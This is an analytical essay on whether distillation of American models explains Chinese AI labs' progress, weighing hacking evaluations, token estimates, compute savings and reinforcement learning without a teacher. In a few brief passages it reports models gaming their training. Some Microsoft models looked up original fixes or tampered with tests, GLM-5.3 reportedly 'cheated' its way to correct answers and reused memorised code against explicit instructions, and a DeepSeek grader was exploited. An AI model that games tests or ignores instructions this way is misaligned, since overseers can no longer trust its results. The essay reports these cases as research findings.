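K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The testers switched off the American companies' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so ordinary customers would not get these results from the American models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

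The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a student trained mostly on Claude's outputs would see few good examples of hacking. It could then match Claude at coding and office work without matching it at attacking software.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but others are simpler. Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking, or had fewer good training tasks for it. The American developers may also have trained for it more heavily. The evaluation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a distilled model with a gap in its skills would look much like an undistilled one whose developer had other priorities.

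### The GLM models

Z.ai's models are harder to reconcile with the White House's description. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in hacking. If distillation carried over everything except hacking, one would expect the model to be further behind in hacking than overall.

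An earlier model, GLM-5.1, outperformed Opus 4.6, the model Z.ai had allegedly distilled, on one private test. Lebovic tested both on ten scenarios built from vulnerabilities that his group had discovered but not published. GLM-5.1 therefore can't have gained all of its ability by copying Opus's successful attacks. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still did better than GLM-5.1.

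The large Qwen 3.5 did well on public benchmarks but very poorly on Lebovic's scenarios. Its successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, regularly outperformed Opus 4.6 on them. If both models learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, then knowing that Alibaba distilled Claude would not help us much to predict how well either would do on an unfamiliar test.

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 shows a similar change between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, not far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8, but it scored 4.6 on the harder version 3.0, where the best model in the comparison scored 34.6. This pattern is close to what the White House described. But GLM-5.3, released two months later, scored 88.2 on version 2.1 and 28.3 on version 3.0. Strong models also get similar scores on any test that has become too easy, whether or not distillation was involved, so close scores on an old benchmark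 are weak evidence for or against it.

GLM-5.3 also improved at hacking. Z.ai reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. In Anthropic's own tests, described in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program's execution in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

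Z.ai wants to advertise GLM-5.3 and Anthropic wants to warn people about it, so both have a reason to report high scores. More neutral testers also rate the model highly, but place it further behind the frontier. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* mentions an independent software engineering ranking that placed the model second to Fable 5.

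If Claude's safeguards keep hacking examples out of a student's training data, GLM-5.3's progress must have come largely from elsewhere. Z.ai says hacking ability emerged faster than it expected as it scaled up the later stages of training. Anthropic says Z.ai had a different American lab's best model solve security exercises, so GLM-5.3 may have learned from that model. The scores fit either explanation, and both could be true.

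### Recovery and memory

The security company Irregular has run tests that bear more directly on compounding error. Its simulated attacks require a model to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover when an approach fails. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in August Kimi K3 became the first open model to complete one of these scenarios. GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. In separate assessments with somewhat different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all 12.

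Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built alternative connections through the simulated networks and repaired its own scripts. A student that had never learned to recover from errors would be unlikely to do this. Still, completing a scenario "at least once" is little evidence of reliability, and ten failures out of 13 could reflect compounding errors, missing skills or both.

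Irregular also found that some correct answers depended on memory. In a separate test, it planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes confirmed what it had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to.

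Using remembered open-source code could make GLM-5.3 look better at finding unfamiliar vulnerabilities than it is. But Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so this behavior doesn't distinguish distilled models from others. Open-source code is widely available for pretraining, and a model can remember it without learning anything from a teacher.

None of these evaluations isolates the effect of distillation. Even comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which share a base model, doesn't separate Claude's alleged contribution from that of Z.ai's own reinforcement learning. To do that, Z.ai would have to repeat the later training without any other lab's outputs and run both versions through the same tests.

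## How much compute and time does distillation save a follower?

Researchers have to estimate the saving indirectly, mostly from the amount of text the labs collected or from experiments on smaller student models. Their estimates range from modest help in the later stages of training to about half a year of progress.

### How much text did the labs collect?

Anthropic counts exchanges, but models train on tokens, and an exchange can contain a hundred tokens or many thousands. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming a round 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges, which would lower the average to about 7,700 tokens if the total were still 100 billion. Interconnects suggested between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens per exchange.

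The table applies the lowest and highest of these rates to the main campaigns. It is only illustrative, because Anthropic has not published the real lengths.

| Campaign, with the date of Anthropic's count | Exchanges | Tokens at 7,700 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.2 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot, February 2026 | 3.4 million | 26 billion | 85 billion |
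| MiniMax, February 2026 | 13 million | 100 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba, June 2026 | 28.8 million | 220 billion | 720 billion |
| DeepSeek, September 2026 | 12.1 million | 93 billion | 300 billion |
| Alibaba, September 2026 | 151 million | 1.2 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

The useful totals could be well below even those in the lower column. When Claude grades an answer, its reply may be only a few hundred tokens long. In a long coding session, the software usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so much of the traffic repeats earlier text. A careful lab will also throw away many of the replies.

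These amounts are small for pretraining. Alibaba pretrained even its tiny Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026). The 220 billion tokens in the table are 0.6% of that, and the 1.2 trillion are about 3%. A given model needs roughly the same compute for each token it trains on, so Alibaba could have trained the model on all of this text with a small fraction of the compute it used for pretraining.

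These amounts are large by the standards of fine-tuning. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* gives about 10 billion tokens for OpenThoughts 3, the open reasoning dataset, and about 500 million for Tülu 3, an open fine-tuning set from 2024. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. At the lower rate, MiniMax collected five times as many tokens as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, and about as many as Olmo 3's entire mid-training mixture.

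DeepSeek's February total of exchanges is less than a third the size of the set it used to distil R1, which supports the Interconnects essay's view that those exchanges would have a negligible effect. But DeepSeek's September count is 80 times larger than the February total, so that view may not hold for its later models.

Several labs probably collected enough text from frontier models to matter in fine-tuning and mid-training, but none collected enough to replace pretraining. How much compute the text saved depends on how a lab would otherwise have taught its model the same things.

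### Epoch's case for a several-fold saving

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay starts from the fact that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A later and broader figure, from 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, is that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The gap for Alibaba, a much bigger company than MiniMax or Z.ai, is presumably smaller than either figure.

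A new method narrows the gap in effective compute between two labs only if it helps the poorer lab more. If both become twice as efficient, a lab with ten times the compute still has ten times the effective compute. Epoch AI applied this test to three ways a poorer lab might catch up.

A follower could invent better methods. DeepSeek has done this several times, and a shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. But testing those ideas also takes compute, and labs already spend most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions also save more in larger training runs, which favours the labs that can run the largest ones. Frontier labs can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore expects the richer labs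 to innovate faster.

A follower could copy the frontier labs' methods without using their outputs, and there are good precedents for this. A small academic team got fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information about how it worked. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, several labs had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its guess for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times that.

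If that guess is right, and DeepSeek is telling the truth about not copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, a follower matched much of a frontier model's ability with a tenth of the compute and hardly any help from distillation. Both conditions are uncertain. Epoch AI also doubts that copying other labs' methods generally saves this much. A follower still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and frontier labs keep improving their models in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on their final runs, which they would not need to do if they could just copy what works. Frontier labs also read the followers' papers and can use their methods.

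The remaining method is training on the frontier model's outputs, which helps the follower far more than the leader because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI's main evidence is DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen2.5 models. Epoch calculates that the distilled models matched other models' scores with several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude less on MATH. It finds such a large difference between the two tests suspicious and looks for examples that cover more skills.

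Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also improved other things, so distillation reduced the number of tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI also distills its larger models into "mini" models, which, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer parameters. Yet people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

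Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation makes a follower several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes distillation as a way to cut costs that doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

"Several times" is a reasonable guess for the savings, but the evidence for it is mixed. The R1 students saved pretraining compute, Olmo 3 saved tokens and the mini models saved parameters, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it isn't clear how to convert one kind of saving into another. OpenAI also owned the mini models' teacher, so it could use all of the teacher's output probabilities. All these students were far smaller than the models that the Chinese labs now train.

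The Apertus paper gives a cleaner measurement, though only for strict distillation on very small models. Apertus is a Swiss family of open models. Its developers trained three small student models on 1.7 trillion tokens to match the probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter model. The compute figures for the smallest student, in units of 10²² operations, compare as follows.

| What the computing was for | Cost |
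|---|---|
| Training the 0.5-billion-parameter student | 0.2 |
| Running the teacher to produce its probabilities | 1.4 |
| Pretraining Qwen3-0.6B, a similar-sized model | 6.5 |
| Pretraining the teacher | 37 |

Training the student and computing the teacher's probabilities together took about a quarter of the compute Alibaba used for Qwen3-0.6B, and the developers report that the students were competitive with other models of their size. But a developer that also had to train the teacher would use about six times as much compute as Alibaba did. Distillation saves the follower so much compute because another company has already trained the teacher.

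### Lambert's lower estimate

Nathan Lambert has written about the same question twice in 2026 and thinks distillation matters less, though he gives no number. In a February Interconnects essay, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which "could meaningfully improve" the later stages of their training. He expected the benefit to be very uneven, because a lab can gain a lot from a frontier model's outputs when it has no training data of its own for a skill, but much less when it already has good data. He did not consider distillation crucial even for those later stages, and doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag between Chinese and American models.

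The essay also calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". A lab that needs synthetic data can run an open model on its own chips, but for Olmo 3 this kind of work took millions of chip-hours. If the lab buys the data through an API, the teacher's servers do that computing instead. This is especially useful to a company that has money but can't get chips.

Distillation also saves labour. Beren (2026) points out in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that American labs pay experts in maths, medicine and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which has become a business worth billions of dollars. A follower can get much of the same quality from a model far more cheaply. Comparisons of training compute leave out this saving, so a several-fold gain in compute may understate how attractive distillation is to a lab.

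In August, Lambert responded to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that labs were distilling during reinforcement learning and that this was becoming more important. Lambert argued that a model as expensive as Fable would cost too much to use this way, and that using a model to grade attempts wouldn't improve results very much anyway. He thinks teacher models matter mainly in supervised fine-tuning and mid-training, and most when a follower enters a new field. For example, American labs are far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark. A follower could collect physics problems, have a frontier model solve them and fine-tune on the solutions, but it would still need to do a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning.

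He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Developers of open reasoning datasets have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better. If so, a follower without access to the newest Claude may lose little, because an older or open model would work well enough.

Epoch AI takes from Lambert both its figure for tokens per exchange and the point that a follower must still do its own reinforcement learning. Their conclusions differ partly because Epoch AI asks how much more compute a follower would need to reach the same level without the outputs, while Lambert asks how much of the finished model's performance comes from the stage that uses them. A few billion tokens of good solutions might add only a few points at that stage, yet save a lot of compute if the lab would otherwise have to find the same solutions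 by trial and error.

Lambert and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* also disagree about whether distillation will matter more or less in future, and the growth of reinforcement learning could support either view. The article reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Lambert expects this growth to make distillation matter less, since a follower can't take over that work from a teacher model. The article argues that a follower can learn from an American model's outputs what that model learned through expensive trial and error. If so, distillation now lets a follower skip more work than before.

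The disagreement is about how much reinforcement learning a student model still needs after training on a good teacher's traces. If it needs nearly as much as it would without them, Lambert is right. If the traces let it skip most of the early attempts, the saving grows as the frontier lab spends more. Nobody has published a comparison of how much reinforcement learning a large model needs with and without the traces.

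### From compute to months

A gain in compute can be turned into time by asking how long ordinary progress would take to produce it. Suppose effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods and data) grows g-fold a year. After t years it has grown by a factor of gᵗ. If distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by k, the gain is worth the time at which gᵗ = k, or

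months gained = 12 × ln k / ln g

If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15). At that rate, doubling effective compute is worth 3.1 months, tripling it 4.9 months, and multiplying it by five 7.1 months. Epoch AI's "several-fold" gain, if it means three- to fivefold, would be worth roughly five to seven months.

The time saved grows with the logarithm of k, so each doubling of k adds 3.1 months. Estimates that distillation cuts compute twofold and eightfold therefore differ by only about six months in time saved.

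The answer also depends on how fast effective compute grows:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× (compute 2×, methods 3×) | 4.6 months | 7.4 months | 10.8 months |
| 15× (compute 5×, methods 3×) | 3.1 months | 4.9 months | 7.1 months |
| 50× (compute 5×, methods 10×) | 2.1 months | 3.4 months | 4.9 months |
| 100× (compute 5×, methods 20×) | 1.8 months | 2.9 months | 4.2 months |

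Distillation saves less time when other improvements come quickly, because the follower would soon have made the same gain anyway. The top row could describe a lab that can't buy many chips because of export controls. Such a lab would need more months to make the same gain without a teacher than a lab whose compute is growing fast.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made a similar estimate. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP estimates that the leading American labs have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. In the formula above, these figures imply that g is about 13 and k is 4, so IFP also estimates a several-fold gain. However, IFP relied partly on the same R1 students as Epoch AI, so its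 estimate isn't independent support for Epoch AI's guess.

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gives a similar proportion. He says in the Hindustan Times article that a lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, so distillation could save a follower slightly less than three to six months.

The measured lag gives a rough check. If g is 15, a tenfold compute gap (k = 10) should leave a follower about 10 months behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of 7 months since 2023, and the 3-month difference corresponds to about a twofold gain. With IFP's 16-fold gap, the expected lag is about 12 months, so the difference is 5 months and the gain is a little over threefold.

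Distillation doesn't explain all of the difference. ChinaTalk points out that a follower also uses methods that American labs have already proven, and can buy training tasks and datasets months later at a much lower price. Chinese labs may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one. But American labs often keep their best models private for months, so the lag between public releases may understate their lead. By this check, a gain of two or three looks more plausible than a gain of five, but the inputs are too rough to rule out five.

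### Why the gain shrinks near the teacher

The formula uses a fixed k, which can't be right for a follower that has nearly caught up. If a fivefold gain is worth seven months, a lab that would otherwise be three months behind would end up four months ahead of the model it was copying. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes, distillation lets a lab reach existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't give access to higher ones. Copying can therefore save a follower at most the time it would otherwise be behind.

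The gain also shrinks well before the student reaches that limit. Suppose the teacher can solve 800 of 1,000 hard problems, including every one the student can solve. If the student starts out solving 200, the teacher can show it how to solve 600 more. If it already solves 760, the teacher can show it how to solve only 40 more, and the lab would need about 15,000 similar problems to get 600 new solutions. The lab would pay for every reply, but 95% of the correct ones would be for problems the student could already solve.

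ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to have had this limit in mind when he banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. LatePost, a Chinese outlet cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, paraphrased him as saying that distilling Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance surpass it. The Information, however, reported that the ban was meant to avoid trouble with the White House.

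But a student can sometimes beat its teacher. According to the Interconnects essay, one of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models was for a time better than the larger Opus, in large part because of good distillation from internal versions of Opus. A lab can select only the teacher's best answers, combine teachers with different strengths, and then improve the student further through reinforcement learning. The limit applies to what the student learns by copying, and the lab has to supply any improvement beyond that.

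### How much of catch-up progress is distillation?

Researchers have also measured how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year. They call this catch-up algorithmic progress. It includes everything that makes a later developer's job easier, such as better methods, better data and distillation.

The highest of the main estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, finds that the training compute needed to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis index fell 16- to about 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores, Scher found each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fitted a line to the falling compute. The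 lower figure is the median rate across the scores, and the higher is an average that gives more weight to the better-documented ones.

The individual lines showed yearly falls ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. Each line has so few models that a single unusual one can change its slope a great deal. Scher's overall estimate is a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

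Other estimates are lower:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), main method | 6× | Mostly pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | About 10×, ranging from 2× to 400× | Mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50× | All training |
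| MIRI | 16× to 60× | All training progress, but mostly pretraining compute |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considers its direct observation, which uses nearly the same method as Scher's, quite unreliable. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also criticised Scher's method. He first argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the weighted average, and Shah withdrew that objection.

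Shah's other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and training compute excludes the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. All three make later models seem to need less compute than they do. Still, Shah agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress, and his forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a fall of about 13-fold, not far below Scher's 20-fold.

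None of these figures isolates the effect of distillation. One way to do that is to remove distilled models and see whether progress slows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left them out of its main analysis, and according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, putting them back made little difference. This is weak evidence that distillation isn't an important cause of progress, because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Many models counted as undistilled may have been trained on another model's outputs.

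Scher argues that the data should include distilled models because anyone trying to catch up will use existing models if they can. He is right to include them when estimating how soon others will match today's frontier. But including them means nobody should use his figure to predict how fast a follower would catch up without distillation.

As a check, Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later and performed better with a tenth of the compute. According to Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report, Alibaba distilled its larger Qwen3 models into the smaller ones, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some of the tenfold saving therefore came from a larger model whose compute isn't counted in the comparison.

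Epoch AI also points out that estimates of this kind usually count only the student's training. Its example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. A few cases like this could make catch-up progress look very fast even if nobody had invented a better way to train a model from scratch.

If k is 3, an assumption in line with Epoch AI's guess, distillation accounts for a factor of three in the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that compute falls 16-fold in the first year, everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 5.3. Distillation's share of the fall is then 40% on the logarithmic scale that determines time. It would be 48% of a tenfold fall and 27% of a 60-fold one. Distillation could therefore be a large part of why followers match last year's frontier with so little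 compute, but better methods, better data and some benchmark scores that overstate ability would still explain more than half of the fall in each case.

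## Can a follower make progress without a stronger model to learn from?

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that a follower lab can make progress without a stronger model to learn from. He says labs use another model's outputs mainly as cold-start data, in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the attempts of the model being trained. He concludes that a lab that lost access to Claude or GPT would train less efficiently but keep improving. Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs, so Millidge has direct knowledge of the practice but also some reason to understate its importance.

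The first step of this argument leaves out some of what the accusers describe. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Alibaba had it help build tasks for reinforcement learning. A teacher can therefore contribute to reinforcement learning, the stage that Millidge treats as the lab's own work. But he is right that the student generates the text it trains on in that stage.

### How reinforcement learning gets started

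Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves. If the model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts and the lab samples n attempts, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Attempts needed for a 73% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 64 |
| 0.5% | 27% | 258 |
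| 0.1% | 6% | about 1,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | about 12,900 |

The model can learn a lot from one success. DeepSeek's method weights each attempt by its distance from the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it gets a weight of +7.9 and each failure gets −0.13. Training then makes the successful solution more likely, so the next batch should contain more successes.

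Cold-start data raises p before this process begins. If training on some of Claude's solutions raised a model's success rate on one kind of problem from 0.01% to 2%, the lab would need about 1/200 as many attempts to find its first success. On problems the model already solves fairly often, the same data would save few attempts.

A lab without a stronger model to learn from can use more compute instead. Millidge suggests sampling many attempts from the lab's own model, fine-tuning it on the correct ones, and repeating. The lab can also start with easier problems and move to harder ones as the model improves. In his experience, getting a first correct answer is rarely what holds a lab back. It is harder to build varied tasks without loopholes the model could exploit, and to keep training stable.

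### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of the argument is from January 2025, when DeepSeek (2025) trained R1-Zero from V3's base model with reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The training rewarded correct final answers and putting the working and the answer in the right format, but the reward didn't specify how to reason.

Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer and began to include self-checks and alternative approaches. The run took 512 Nvidia H800 chips a little over eight days. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $202,000, not counting the base model or earlier experiments.

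The table compares R1-Zero with R1, which DeepSeek did fine-tune on example solutions, and with OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
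| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 | not given |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 87.6 | not given |

R1-Zero matched o1 in maths and science but was much worse at most other things. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It also did poorly at writing and open questions because its training had rewarded neither.

DeepSeek fixed most of this with cold-start data made from R1-Zero's own solutions. It sampled several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model fine-tuned on these examples scored 59.0 on AIME, and a round of reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0.

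This result supports both sides. Training on a few thousand worked solutions raised the base model's score from 15.6 to 59.0, most of the way to R1-Zero's level, which is why a follower would want a stronger model's solutions. But these solutions came from DeepSeek's own model, which cost about $200,000 to train.

The main objection is that the base model had already been trained on a lot of AI-written text. DeepSeek found answers from OpenAI's models in its web data, and it acknowledges that the training data also included a significant volume of reasoning traces. It says these traces helped the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. R1-Zero therefore shows that a lab can skip the example solutions after pretraining, but not that a model can learn to reason this well from human text alone.

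DeepSeek tried to answer the objection with an older base model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so it can't have been trained on traces from o1 or its successors. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba fine-tuned in the ordinary way. On the 2025 competition the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So a model can gain from reinforcement learning without having been trained on a reasoning model's traces. However, its training data could still have included shorter worked answers by GPT-4, and 22% is far below R1-Zero's 78%. The control doesn't show how much of R1-Zero's score depended on its base model's training data.

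A result for medium-sized models fits Millidge's view less well. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0 on AIME. The same base model fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 72.6 and also did better on the three other tests. DeepSeek concluded that smaller models trained with reinforcement learning might never match distilled ones, even with enormous computing power. In its early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters had made no meaningful progress on AIME.

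A lab that can train only small models may therefore lose more than efficiency if it has no stronger model to learn from. The accused labs, however, can train large models of their own and distil them into smaller ones, as DeepSeek did.

### A Microsoft model without a teacher

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes a much larger and more recent attempt. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Microsoft says it trained the model without distilling any other company's models.

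Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, added no synthetic text, and tried to remove AI-written material from its collected text. Mid-training used another 3.55 trillion tokens selected from the same data. Microsoft says the model had therefore not been trained on any reasoning traces when reinforcement learning began. The company then trained three specialist models, one for science and maths, one for coding and using tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It fine-tuned a single model on the specialist models' traces and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

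Three of the models that Microsoft used for comparison come from developers accused of distilling American models.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | 96.4 | not given | 95.3 | not given |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition maths) | 84.9 | 92.7 | 95.2 | 82.6 | not given |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 91.3 |
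| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 52.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 53.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.0 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 65.4 |

Microsoft's model comes close to Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, on one software test but falls far behind it on another. On 1,276 everyday tasks, human raters preferred Opus 4.6 in 52% of cases and Microsoft's model in 43%. Against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, Microsoft's model won 49% and lost 45%.

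The Chinese models lead in every comparison but one. It is unclear how much of that lead comes from distillation, because too much else differs. Microsoft's model was its first in-house reasoning model, while DeepSeek had been building them for well over a year. Microsoft also gave its model no practice on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, where the gap is largest. The other models' scores come from their developers, who may have tested under different conditions.

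Millidge welcomes the Microsoft result but doubts that the company removed every reasoning trace from its data, because the web is now full of them. Microsoft also used language models to extract problems from textbooks, build and rewrite coding tasks, and grade some of the attempts. If any of these was a stronger model from another developer, Microsoft had some of the help that a teacher gives during reinforcement learning, even though its own model never trained on the teacher's solutions.

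Even allowing for both doubts, this is good evidence that a rich company can build a competitive reasoning model without collecting a rival's traces, but weaker evidence that a company with few chips can do the same.

### Tasks, checkers and chips

Reinforcement learning needs problems to attempt, a reliable way to check the attempts, and the chips to generate them. Critics of Millidge's view can argue that followers lack these more than they lack solutions from a stronger model.

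The number of problems has grown quickly. DeepSeek lists roughly 80,000 maths, coding, science and logic problems for its reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI built a set of more than 5 million science and maths problems, with about 550,000 in the hardest part, and added 160,000 competitive programming problems.

Realistic software tasks take more work. Microsoft started with 102 million pull requests (proposed code changes) from GitHub. About 4.87 million of them came with tests and a description of the problem to fix. A language model agent built a working environment for 2.08 million of these, and 265,617 passed all the later checks. The pull requests are public, so a Chinese lab could do the same. It would need good engineers, plenty of computing power and a capable model to run the process, and it could use its own model for this.

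Microsoft also filters problems by difficulty. It makes 16 attempts at a problem and goes on to the full 128 only if between 5% and 80% of them succeed. It then trains on the problem only if between 10% and 80% of all the attempts are correct. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time would almost never pass. Microsoft can drop it because it has millions of others, and the model may improve enough to learn from it later. A lab with only a few hundred problems in a new field has fewer to spare, so a teacher's solutions to the hard ones could help a lot.

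Checking answers is also difficult. During training, some of Microsoft's models looked up the original fix online, searched for it in the project's history or tampered with the tests. In tasks like writing, no program can judge the answer. When DeepSeek used a trained grader for helpfulness, the grader's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore limited this kind of training to the last 400 steps and relied on human-checked examples for much of the rest.

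Millidge says a lab has to solve these two problems by its own engineering. That is mostly right, but a teacher model can help with both, so a lab that lost its teacher would lose this help as well as the cold-start data.

Reinforcement learning also takes many chips. Microsoft's largest job used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 4,096 of them only to generate attempts. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Nathan Lambert told Shao that the labs he visited train on Nvidia chips but can run their finished models on Huawei's. Generating attempts also means running a model, so these labs might be able to use Huawei chips for part of that work. But Microsoft found that even tiny numerical differences between the system that generates attempts and the one that trains on them can destabilise a long run. Using two makers' chips would probably make these differences harder to control.

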